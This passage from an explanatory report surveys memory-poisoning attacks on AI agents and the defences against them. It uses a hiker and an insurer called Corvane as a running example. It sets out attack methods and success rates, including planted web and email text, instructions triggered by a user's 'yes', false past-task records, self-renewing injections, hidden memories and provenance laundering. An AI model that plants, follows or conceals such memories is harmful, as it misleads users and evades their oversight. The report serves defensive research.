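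The researchers chose documents that had already succeeded in the laboratory with the same model, so these results don't show how often a hostile document works. If the laboratory had copied the products perfectly, the result would have been close to 25 out of 25. The test shows that real assistants would store such memories and that the reconstructions of ChatGPT and Claude were good. It covered only storing, so the evidence for the later steps comes from the simulations.

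### Why the user is unlikely to notice

A false preference is harmful because it looks like the information an agent's memory is meant to hold. Pulipaka and colleagues call this contextual assimilation. The model doesn't have to choose between the user and the attacker, because it treats the false preference as the user's own. When the hiker's agent puts Corvane first and adds that this suits her, the answer looks more personal than an uncorrupted one would.

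TechRadar's account of the Forcepoint analysis has a similar example. A month after the assistant reads a page with hidden text, the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant tells her to contact a travel company that the attacker planted.

The note doesn't have to name a product. The researchers found that models often treat an invented health problem or money worry as a firm requirement and reshape the whole answer around it. Suppose the false memory says that the hiker is short of money. The agent then looks for the cheapest policy for Norway, finds that it is Corvane's, and correctly recommends it as the cheapest. Searching her memories for "Corvane" would find nothing, because the false memory doesn't mention the company.

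The assistants' instructions can make false memories harder to spot. According to the reconstructed versions, both Claude and Gemini are instructed to avoid phrases such as "based on what I know about you", so that personal answers sound natural. This is reasonable when the memories are true, but if a memory is false, a user who read "because you prefer Corvane" could object that she doesn't.

### Warnings and labels

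The simplest defence the researchers tested is a short warning in the system prompt, telling the model not to save anything from outside content unless the user confirms it. For the second defence, a program rewrote this warning many times, based on cases where earlier versions had failed. The optimised warning tells the model to work out which words the user typed and to save something only if the user asked for it in those words. A third defence marks the document as untrusted, with a label before and after it and a reminder at the end. The fourth combines these marks with the simple warning.

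The table gives injection rates in percent for behaviour goals when the model has its own memory tool.

| Model | No defence | Simple warning | Optimised warning | Marked document | Marks and simple warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 69.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
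| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 | 68.2 |

The same warning sentence stopped the attack completely on Gemini but had almost no effect on GPT-5.4, so a developer who tests a warning on one model learns little about whether it will work on another. Some defences also weakened against adapted attacks, most of all the optimised warning on Kimi K2.6, where the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

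The warnings didn't stop users from saving things on purpose. The models called the memory tool in 839 of the 840 trials where users directly asked them to remember something, but none of those trials included a document. The forwarded flight confirmation is a harder case. Under the optimised warning, the agent shouldn't save the flight dates, and the study doesn't measure how often users would have wanted them saved.

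### Scanning documents and reading activations

Another model can scan each document before the assistant reads it. The researchers had five open models look for planted instructions and mark where each one began and ended, so that software could remove only that passage. The best, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and located the passage in 96–99% of them. The smallest flagged only 68–86%. None of the five flagged a clean document.

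The scanner may do worse on the open web than that last result suggests. A fairer test would include articles about prompt injection, which quote planted instructions without being hostile and produced many of the false matches in Khodayari and colleagues' survey of web pages. The tests also measured only whether the scanner found the passage, so the effect on what assistants store is still unknown.

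The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes as a model reads. A probe is a small classifier that uses only these numbers to tell two kinds of input apart. The training set came from just 125 documents, each in a clean version and in versions with the planted text at the end or at a random place.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random poisoned document above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best single-layer probes scored 0.93–0.99 across six open models. Moving the planted text around changed the score by less than 0.005.

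A high AUROC isn't enough for everyday use, because hostile documents are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages per million. A probe that wrongly flagged only 1% of clean pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million pages, so it could be used to trigger a closer check but not to block pages by itself. It's also unclear what the probes detect. Any passage that doesn't belong in its document might produce a similar signal. Comparing the planted text with a harmless insertion would help settle this.

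Probes need access to a model's internals, so only the companies behind GPT-5.5 and Claude could run them on those models. A probe trained on one open model transferred to others, scoring 0.74–0.85, but only after the researchers had mathematically aligned the two models' activations. With a cruder alignment, the scores fell to 0.48–0.54, about the level of chance.

They also found that models pay more attention to the planted text when the attack succeeds. Attention here measures how much each earlier word affects the next one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measurement covers everything the model writes, and a model that is saving the false memory has to copy it from the document, which takes attention. GPT-OSS-20B also attended to the planted text, but it never stored anything in 250 trials.

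### What later work adds

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act when an agent stores a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before a memory affects a decision. Pulipaka and colleagues tested only defences that act before or during storage, so their study offers no tested remedy for a false memory that is already stored. They didn't test whether users can find and delete false memories, or whether a record of each memory's source would help.

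It is also still a single study. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI systems, notes in an undated catalogue entry on Pulipaka and colleagues that independent reproduction is not documented. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites the work among that year's attacks on memory but does not repeat the experiment. Pulipaka and colleagues write that they checked the support channels of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a way to share their findings.

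*MemPoison* (2026), which ran separate tests two months later, comes closest to outside support. It found that poisoned memories pushed answers towards the attacker's target regardless of the model or memory system. No single family of defences stopped this at every stage.

*MemPoison* also included memories that look harmless when the agent stores them. Some do damage only when a certain trigger appears, and others only when the agent retrieves two of them together. For example, one note might record that the hiker trusts a particular comparison site, and another that this site ranks Corvane first. Checks made when memories are stored worked mainly against the most obvious kind of poisoning, and a check that examines these two notes separately would probably accept both.

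## Agents that save what they read while browsing

In the tests of sleeper memory poisoning, the user gave the assistant the hostile document. An agent that browses can come across such a document by itself while working on a task unrelated to the attacker's goal.

Suppose the hiker asks her agent which mountain huts in Norway she has to book in advance. The agent opens a few pages, including an accurate guide to the huts published by Corvane. The guide also says that hikers in Norway normally insure with Corvane. The agent answers the question about huts correctly. When the session ends, the software condenses its record of the task, including the text of the pages, into notes for later sessions, and one of those notes contains the remark about Corvane. When she asks about insurance a month later, the agent loads that note, even if the guide no longer appears in any search.

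Search poisoning turns into memory poisoning when the agent saves text from a poisoned page. The page has to appear in the search results only once, and it can appear in a search about huts, where Corvane has less competition than in a search about insurance. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Wei Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks of this kind on web agents, where the agent encounters the planted text as ordinary content while doing its task.

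### Four channels and nine weaknesses

Content from a web page can enter an agent's memory through an explicit instruction, a standing policy, a summary or a new procedure. Dash and colleagues call these four routes "write channels" and list nine weaknesses that let outsiders exploit them.

Two of the weaknesses are in the model, which confuses instructions with data and loses track of sources. Two more are in the developer's instructions, which include a vague policy on what to save and a summary-writing prompt that doesn't require the model to treat trusted and untrusted sources differently.

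The other five weaknesses are in the software. Once the agent decides to save an entry, nothing checks it before it is saved. Text from all sources shares one context. An outsider can trigger a summary with a page long enough to fill that context. Nobody inspects a new procedure before the agent stores it. Finally, some agents refine their procedures with use and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed, so a planted step becomes more entrenched each time it runs without one.

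Dash and colleagues then describe six classes of attack. Corvane's hut guide could use any of them:

- It could openly instruct the agent to save a preference for Corvane.
- It could make the instruction wait until the user says something like "yes", so that her own reply seems to approve it.
- It could repeat the claim about Corvane in several wordings, because a summary tends to keep whatever comes up often.
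- It could state the claim once, as common knowledge.
- It could include what looks like the record of an earlier task, in which buying Corvane's cover worked out well.
- It could get the agent to build a trip-planning procedure that has a Corvane step in it.

The benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases, 600 for each of the first five classes and 240 for the last. The tests covered two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "Stored" is the percentage of cases in which the false entry ended up in memory. "Used" is the percentage of those stored entries that influenced the agent in a later session on a related subject.

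| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, used | Hermes, stored | Hermes, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to save | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Instruction that waits for a "yes" | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repeated claim | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| Plausible fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| False record of a past task | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Planted step in a procedure | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 |

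(OpenClaw doesn't turn tasks into procedures, so the last attack doesn't apply to it.)

Multiplying each attack's storage rate by its use rate, then averaging across attacks, gives a success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. The paper's headline averages of 50% stored and 41% used combine the two agents, which behave too differently for the averages to describe either one.

Since both agents ran on the same model, the difference must come from the software. Hermes saves more freely and condenses its memory once it passes 2,200 characters, a limit that a single web page can easily reach. It also puts its memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw loads memories only when the model searches for them. The remark in the hut guide is a plausible fact, so it would have succeeded in about one in 200 attempts on OpenClaw and more than one in four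 on Hermes.

These rates may not apply to real browsing. For web pages and emails, the researchers put the text directly into the agent's context, labelled it as external data, and told the agent not to trust it. An agent that fetches a page itself may get no such warning. The researchers also tested only one model.

### When the software saves every session

Some memory systems process the whole record of every session, even if the model saves nothing. *MemoryDojo* compares five such systems over long sequences of tasks to measure the total damage one planted text does.

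The benchmark has 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, with each task run in a new session. In 93 sequences, all the tasks come from one area: office work, travel, banking or workplace chat. Another 31 mix the four areas, and the last 31 also mix them but start with a memory already filled with ordinary conversations. In the main tests, the attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool's output during the first task.

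The attacker's goal depends on the area. In travel, the attacker wants to change the agent's advice so that it recommends a particular hotel. In the other three areas, the goal is an action by the agent, which is to send an email, transfer ten dollars or send a direct message.

The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6-Luna on the single-area sequences. An automated attacker refined the planted text for each memory system. The last column instead gives the share of later tasks affected by a simpler, unrefined text.

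| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once | Later tasks affected, simple text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 44.0 | 71.0 | 21.0 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 15.3 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 29.8 | 66.7 | 20.4 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 | 7.9 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 30.1 | 7.8 |

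Four of the five systems stored the planted text almost every time, so most of the differences between the systems arise after storage. Graphiti keeps the full record of a session but returns only short facts about how things are related, and the planted text often isn't among them. Mem0 extracts facts before storing anything, which sometimes removes the planted text.

When an agent retrieves a false memory and acts on it, the record of that session can produce another false memory. With the refined texts, 37–63% of the later sessions that retrieved any poison included at least one of these newer memories, depending on the memory system. If the hiker deleted the first Corvane note, she might leave behind the memories that came from it. To find them, she would need a record of which memories came from which.

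A fuller memory weakened the attack considerably. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations and then mixed tasks from all four areas, the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%. Letta, previously the most affected system, dropped to zero. Memora had the highest rate, at 5.3%. Even so, 45% of the sequences were affected at least once, because each had about 21 later tasks on average. After a year of use, a personal agent's memory is probably closer to this condition than to empty.

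### What a browsing injection rate leaves out

Companies publish safety reports on their new models, called system cards, which can include how often prompt injection succeeds while the model browses. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's memory is safe. Dash and colleagues point out that standard injection tests such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent count only what happens in the session where the agent reads the hostile text.

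*MemoryDojo* measures both an attack's immediate success and its effect on later tasks, and either rate can be much higher than the other. With GPT-5.4-mini and Graphiti, the attack succeeded immediately in 50.5% of runs but affected only 0.3% of later tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna and Letta, it succeeded immediately in 25.8% of runs and affected 46.3% of later tasks. The success rate during browsing is therefore a poor guide to the effect of stored content, which has to be tested with the memory system and at least one later session.

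The most effective wording also differs. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested a standard injection text from AgentDojo on agents with memory. The agents stored it about as often as texts written for memory poisoning, but it changed their later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases, mainly because they rarely retrieved it. An injection test also doesn't cover the remark in the hut guide, because the remark isn't an instruction.

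### Planted text that renews itself

*Zombie Agents*, from February 2026, is the study closest to the hut example in how the attack is delivered. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a web agent that could search, read pages and run commands, and tested it with Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agent first did tasks that led it to a poisoned page, then 20 unrelated tasks. The study measured whether the agent's actions changed, counting the attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's command during one of the unrelated tasks, for instance by sending out the conversation history.

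One version of the agent kept only a window of its most recent text, so ordinary injections disappeared once newer text filled the window. Yang and colleagues' text stayed for the whole test because it made the agent return to the attacker's page and reread the instructions before every action. The effect would presumably end if somebody took the page down.

The other version searched a database of 3,000 entries. After 300 rounds of exposure, the database held about 240 copies of the planted text. When the software loaded the 50 closest entries for a new task, around 23 of them were poisoned. Torres and colleagues object that a memory system that simply removed duplicates would prevent this. The hiker's agent is also unlikely to visit one hut guide 300 times.

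The attack's success depended heavily on how the agent wrote its memories. It succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, but only about 12% when it stored written reflections on its experience and 3–15% when it stored refined lessons. Summarising therefore prevented most of the attacks, but Yang and colleagues don't accept it as a defence, since even a 15% success rate leaves an attacker able to run commands.

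But their text was a long block of orders, which an agent can easily drop when it summarizes a page. A short claim may be more likely to stay in the summary. In MPBench, claims repeated across a text got through the summary and into memory in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on Hermes. Corvane's remark is one sentence long and sounds like information about Norway, so an agent summarizing the hut research has little reason to leave it out.

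### Emails the agent reads on its own

An agent that checks an inbox can take in planted text without searching for anything. Anyone who knows the user's email address can send it such text, and many agents read new mail on a schedule, without a request from the user.

Torres and colleagues tested this on five memory agents (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) with four models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They wrote 16 scenarios in which an email or a calendar invitation contained false information, such as a changed address for a colleague, and ran each one five times. Each agent's memory already held records of a simulated working week.

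The agents stored the false information about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. ExpeL acted on it least, in 28–63% of cases depending on the model, because it treats memories as examples of past attempts rather than as facts. The averages come from many runs of only 16 scenarios, so a different set of emails could give quite different figures.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, added the condition that the agent's reply must not reveal the attack. If the agent mentions that it has saved something from an email, the user can object. Their benchmark, WhisperBench, has 108 cases. They used 52 to train MemGhost, a small model that writes one email to plant any given false memory, and the other 56 to test it. The training used a simulated agent, with no feedback from the real ones.

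OpenClaw ran four of the models in the table, and an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software ran the two Claude models. The first four columns of figures cover sessions in which the user asked the agent to check her mail, and the last covers scheduled checks. All figures are percentages of the 56 cases.

| Model | Stored | Hidden from the user | Later effect | All three | All three, scheduled check |
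|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 48.2 | 48.2 | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9 | 80.4 | 89.3 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.3 | 96.4 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4 | 51.8 | 85.7 | 42.9 | 75.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 98.2 | 21.4 | 85.7 | 21.4 | 78.6 |

Every model did worse on scheduled checks, partly because the agent often sends the user no message after one. MiniMax-M2.5 did well when the user was present because it tends to print its reasoning in its replies, so the user could read about the false memory as the agent saved it.

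The attack has to be sophisticated, at least against the stronger models. Five simple handwritten versions never succeeded on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figures for later effect somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers started with 200 cases and kept only the 108 in which a false memory, inserted directly, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. They also assumed that the email had already got past any spam filter.

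In another test, the user's request also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack's rate of complete success fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This precaution takes little effort, but it mostly exposes the false memory rather than preventing it. GPT-5.4 still stored the memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%. The user has to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. She also can't ask for a report during a scheduled check, though a developer could make the agent report every new memory.

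### Changed actions and changed advice

Most of this research is about actions the agent takes, such as the commands in *Zombie Agents* and the misdirected emails in Torres and colleagues' scenarios. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that plants a dormant memory. When the user later discusses her finances, health or identity, the memory becomes active and the agent sends the information to the attacker. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the agent stores a rule from an outside source while answering a question about it, and later adds the attacker's account to a calendar event as a guest.

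Three benchmarks mix the two kinds of harm. MPBench counts any action, tool call or answer that reflects the false memory, and recommendation poisoning is one of its six attacker goals. WhisperBench covers false facts and false preferences in areas such as health, money and computer security. *MemPoison* checks whether the response matches the attacker's target, whatever that target is. None of the three reports recommendations separately in its main results. The clearest case of changed advice is the hotel in *MemoryDojo*. It was the goal in 23 of the 93 single-area sequences, but the table above combines its results with those for the other goals.

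The rates measured for actions may not hold for recommendations like the hiker's. Changing a recommendation should be easier in one way, because the agent only has to write a sentence, while a transfer or an email requires a tool call that software can block or ask her to approve. Zhang and colleagues found that models stored false memories about computer security as readily as other false memories but acted on them less often, a difference the researchers attributed to safety training. A preference for an insurer is unlikely to trigger that training.

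### Agents that retrieve the poison and ignore it

An assistant can have a false memory in its context and still answer correctly. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora, Menon and Wang trained an attacker against an assistant that could use tools to look up facts. The attacker learned to get its text stored and retrieved, but it usually failed to change the assistant's answers.

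Other tests also found that stored poison often fails to influence an agent's later behavior. In MPBench, only 17% of the false entries stored on OpenClaw had any later influence. With the simple texts in *MemoryDojo*, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 14–24% of the later tasks in which it retrieved the poison. Refined texts raised that rate to 29–64%, so a more careful attacker can make stored poison work more often.

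Arora and colleagues conclude that defences should concentrate on the last step. This makes sense for facts that an agent can look up. If the hiker's agent opens Corvane's policy document, it will find that the policy excludes mountain rescue, whatever it has read in the note about what other hikers do. But the agent can't use a tool to check whether she prefers Corvane, so it would have to ask her.

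### Filters at the moment of writing

A defence can also try to keep the false entry out of memory, for example by scanning incoming text with a detector built for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84.4% of the attacks with telltale wording and 42.5% of those without, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. When Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with ChatGPT on their own emails, it caught 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request.

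The scanners in the planted-document tests did much better, but those documents contained open requests for the assistant to save something. Retraining helped two of Dash and colleagues' detectors with the less obvious attacks, though both still missed more than half of them. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 18.3% to 46.7% and CommandSans's from 28.3% to 43.3%. PIGuard's false alarm rate also rose, from 0.3% to 5.3%.

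Another option is to check the proposed memory itself, just before the software stores it. *MemPoison* tests this on 1,227 cases and ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash. The cases include single false records, records that are harmful only in combination, and records that take effect only after a trigger. The table gives the percentage of responses that matched the attacker's target.

| Defence | Single record | Several records together | Record with a trigger |
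|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check when writing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Judgement by a language model when writing | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Weighting by source when retrieving | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Several defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

The consistency check removed about 90% of the corruption from single records, but only a little over half from combined records. The researchers' term for this weakness, "structural blind spot", is too strong because the check still gave partial protection. The check had little effect on ordinary tasks, where accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.7%.

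In contrast, weighting by source barely helped against single records but worked well against combinations, probably because a combined attack fails if the software leaves out even one of the pieces.

What the filter checks for also matters. Torres and colleagues first had a language model decide whether each proposed memory would be useful later. That let through about 97% of the false memories with GPT-5.4-mini and 80% with DeepSeek, which isn't surprising, because a false memory such as a colleague's new address looks like something an assistant should remember. They then wrote a seven-point checklist that includes whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour, where it came from and whether it contradicts other memories. This reduced the share stored to 15% on average with three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, still admitted 77%.

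Adding a second check, run when the agent retrieved a memory, cut the attacks' overall success rate to below 12% on those three models and to 20% on Llama. The agents' answers to ordinary questions got only slightly worse. But the attackers in these tests didn't know about the checklist, and MemGhost's results suggest that an attacker who can practise against a copy of the defence would do better.

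It is also unclear how such a checklist would treat the note from the hut guide. Torres and colleagues used office tasks, in which a false memory typically led the agent to redirect a message or reveal something private. The Corvane note contains no instruction, names no recipient and contradicts nothing the hiker has said. Its only suspicious feature is that it came from a page Corvane published, and the filter can use that only if the software kept the page's address when it wrote the summary.

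## Tracking what each memory was derived from

The hiker's agent could treat the note about Corvane with suspicion if its software had kept a record that the note came from Corvane's own page. Ouyang and Hou (2026) propose MemLineage, a system that stores such a record with every memory and copies it to any new memory the agent writes from old ones. MemLineage uses these records to block risky actions that rely on an outsider's text.

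### What the record contains

Suppose the software ends the hut research by writing the note "Book huts early; hikers in Norway usually insure with Corvane". MemLineage stores the hut guide as one entry and the note as another. Each entry has a record, and these are the main fields:

| Field | What it holds | For this note |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The user, the agent, a tool or an outside source | The agent |
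| Source hash | A fingerprint of the original data | The hut guide's fingerprint |
| Context hash | A fingerprint of the model's whole context at the time | Covers her question, the guide and the other pages |
| Time | When the software wrote the entry | The day of the hut research |
| Trust level | A number from 0 to 3, where higher is less safe | 3 |
| Parents | The earlier entries behind it, each with a weight for its influence | The hut guide, at perhaps 0.8 |
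| Signature | Evidence of who wrote the record and that nobody has changed it since | Made with the agent's key |

Level 0 is for the user's own words and entries she has authorised, and level 3 is for outside text such as web pages. Level 1 is for entries the model derives from trusted material, and level 2 is for entries it derives from untrusted material, though a summary of a level 3 page can also get a 3.

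A hash is a short string that software computes from a text, and changing one letter of the text changes the hash. An investigator can therefore use the source hash to check whether a saved copy of the guide is the version the agent read. If Corvane has since rewritten the page and no copy was saved, the investigator can't recover the old text from the hash.

### Signatures and the log

Each registered writer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which the software keeps in a list. The software uses the private key to compute a signature from all the other fields in the record. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. If someone changed the note's trust level from 3 to 0, the signature would no longer match, and the software would discard the note when it next tried to load it. It also discards entries from writers whose keys aren't on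 the list.

Signatures don't show whether someone has removed an entry, so MemLineage also keeps a log that only grows. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The root depends on every entry, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect a later change to the entries it covered. Proving that one entry is in a log of 1,000 takes about ten hashes. The design comes from Certificate Transparency, a 2013 scheme for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

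When a user deletes a memory, the software adds a marker with the entry's identifier and the reason for the deletion, and leaves the original line in the log. The hiker could delete the Corvane note and still show later that it had existed. All of this assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the computer that holds the keys and the log.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a similar signed record and adds an expiry date and a link to the user request that led to the entry. With that link, the hiker could see that the note about insurance came from a question about huts.

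### How a summary hides its source

A valid signature proves that the agent wrote an entry, but the agent also signs its summaries of hostile pages. In the hiker's case, the source could disappear in two steps. First, the agent reduces the hut research to a note saying that hikers in Norway usually insure with Corvane. A few weeks later, it merges her travel notes into a profile and shortens that note to "Norway trip: insurance with Corvane". When she asks about insurance, the entry looks like a choice she has already made.

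The agent wrote both entries, and both signatures are valid. Corvane never wrote to her memory directly, and its guide contained no instructions. Untrusted content is laundered when it gains a trusted label because the agent restated it. A system that checks only signatures can't tell a laundered claim from an honest summary.

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave outside text to six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and asked for helpful memories, without asking the models to track sources. On cases adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark, 95.8–100% of the memories presented the outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The agent carried out the attacker's action less often, in 49% of cases when it used the largest Qwen model's memories. Current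 models may track sources more carefully, but an ordinary request for a summary doesn't include an instruction to do so.

Laundering doesn't require a memory feature. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examined the same loss of sources in coding agents that condense long conversations. A developer can add a check where a memory manager chooses what to save, but a program that condenses a conversation has to process everything in it, including any hostile text.

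### Passing the label on

MemLineage treats memory as a graph. If entry p was in the model's context when the software wrote entry c, the graph has an arrow from p to c. Each arrow has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 that estimates how much p influenced c. The software then computes the trust level of c from its parents:

trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p)

The developer chooses the threshold τ (tau). The expression 1[w(p, c) > τ] equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold and 0 if it isn't, so parents with low weights drop out. Larger values are less safe, so the maximum comes from the least trustworthy remaining parent.

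Suppose τ is 0.3 and the note has two parents, the hiker's question (level 0, weight 0.9) and the hut guide (level 3, weight 0.8). Both weights are above 0.3, so the note gets the higher of the two levels, 3. If the guide's weight were only 0.2, the guide would not count and the note would get level 0, the same as the hiker's own words.

As long as every link is strong, the Corvane note keeps its untrusted label however many times the software rewrites it. Suppose that in a chain of entries p₀, p₁, …, pₖ, each entry is a parent of the next, every weight is above τ, and p₀ has a level of at least 2. When the software computes the level of p₁, the term for p₀ is 1 × trust(p₀), which is at least 2. A maximum is never smaller than any of its terms, so p₁ also has a level of at least 2. The same argument applies to each later entry, up to pₖ.

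The basic idea is a form of taint tracking, which carries an "untrusted" label from a source to everything derived from it. *ClawMMU* (2026), which uses a similar rule, traces the idea to Biba's low-water-mark policy of 1977, under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. In agents, unlike in earlier systems, a language model produces the derived data, so the software has to estimate which inputs influenced it.

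The graph also helps with cleaning up. If the hiker finds out about the hut guide, the software can follow the arrows forward from it and delete it along with the note and the line in her profile.

One drawback is that the label applies to the whole entry. If the travel profile also contains her budget, which she typed herself, the budget gets the same level 3 as the remark about Corvane. Xu and colleagues' rule instead gives each claim in a memory the authority of that claim's least trusted source, so her budget would stay trusted, as long as the software can work out which source supports which claim.

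### Estimating influence

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights:

- The coarse method gives a weight of 1 to every entry in the context. It costs nothing and misses no recorded parent, but it also marks as untrusted anything unrelated that the agent happens to write down after reading the hut guide.
- A second language model can act as a judge and score how much each parent influenced the new entry. This produces fewer false labels but adds a model call every time the agent writes a memory. The judge also has to read the attacker's text, which may be written to manipulate it.
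- The software can add up the attention that the model paid to each parent while writing. Like the probes for planted text, this needs access to the model's internals.

The paper's introduction lists all three as tested, but the attention method has no results, and a script stood in for the judge. The script's scores faded with each rewriting. It gave the first link a weight of 0.9 and multiplied the weight by 0.7 for each later link:

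| Link | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.900 | 0.630 | 0.441 | 0.309 | 0.216 |

The fifth weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.216. The label survives all five links only if the threshold τ is below this weight, the smallest of the five. Ouyang and Hou recommend 0.10 or lower because they tested only 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 1, and 0.10 is the largest of these below 0.216. A threshold of 0.20 would also have worked. Raising the threshold weakens the defence because more links drop out.

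Ouyang and Hou call this fading realistic, but they didn't measure it, and a real judge's scores might not fade this way. The fifth summary may have little in common with the hut guide, but the judge compares it with the fourth summary, and those two could be nearly identical. A good judge might therefore score every link at 0.9, while a poor one might miss the second link, and then a threshold chosen for five steps wouldn't help.

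### The gate and its tests

When the agent loads a memory, MemLineage checks the signature and the log and shows the trust level to the model. The protection comes from a gate outside the model, which checks which memories support each detail of a sensitive tool call, such as a payment, email or file change. If the account number for a payment comes from an untrusted memory, the gate can block the payment, ask the user, or replace the number with one from a trusted source such as a verified bill.

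Checking each detail separately keeps the agent more useful than blocking every sensitive action whenever trusted and untrusted material share the context. In 13 scripted cases with such a mixed context, the blanket rule blocked the action every time, while MemLineage's rule allowed it in 9 cases and still kept out all of the attacker's values.

The main test doesn't involve a language model. Scripts play both the attacker and the agent, so the outcome is the same every time:

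| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted entries from an unregistered writer | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Planted entries with the agent's own signature | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent's summary of a planted text | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

The first row imitates AgentPoison, and the second imitates MemoryGraft, an attack that plants false records of past tasks. The third is the laundering attack. The test confirms that the software follows its rule and that signatures alone aren't enough. It can't show how often the rule would protect a real agent, because the scripts supplied the links between entries.

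Ouyang and Hou also ran a small test with real models, in which the agent summarised a vendor's document in one session and loaded only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted action in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did, but with so few trials, the true rates could still be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini.

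They then added the gate to AgentDojo and tested GPT-5.3-Codex on three banking tasks paired with two attacks. In the default set-up, the agent behaved normally. In the deliberately vulnerable set-up, it treated records in tool output as trusted instructions, and the attacker's text imitated such a record.

| Set-up | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
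| Default | Block | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Default | Replace with a trusted value | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Vulnerable | None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Vulnerable | Block | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Vulnerable | Replace with a trusted value | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The drop from six successful attacks to none applies to an agent that the researchers had made easy to fool. For the normal agent, the difference was one attack. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so the researchers had to supply the source labels themselves, and they took the trusted values from the benchmark's own answers. The experiment therefore tests the gate, but not whether lineage survives real summarising.

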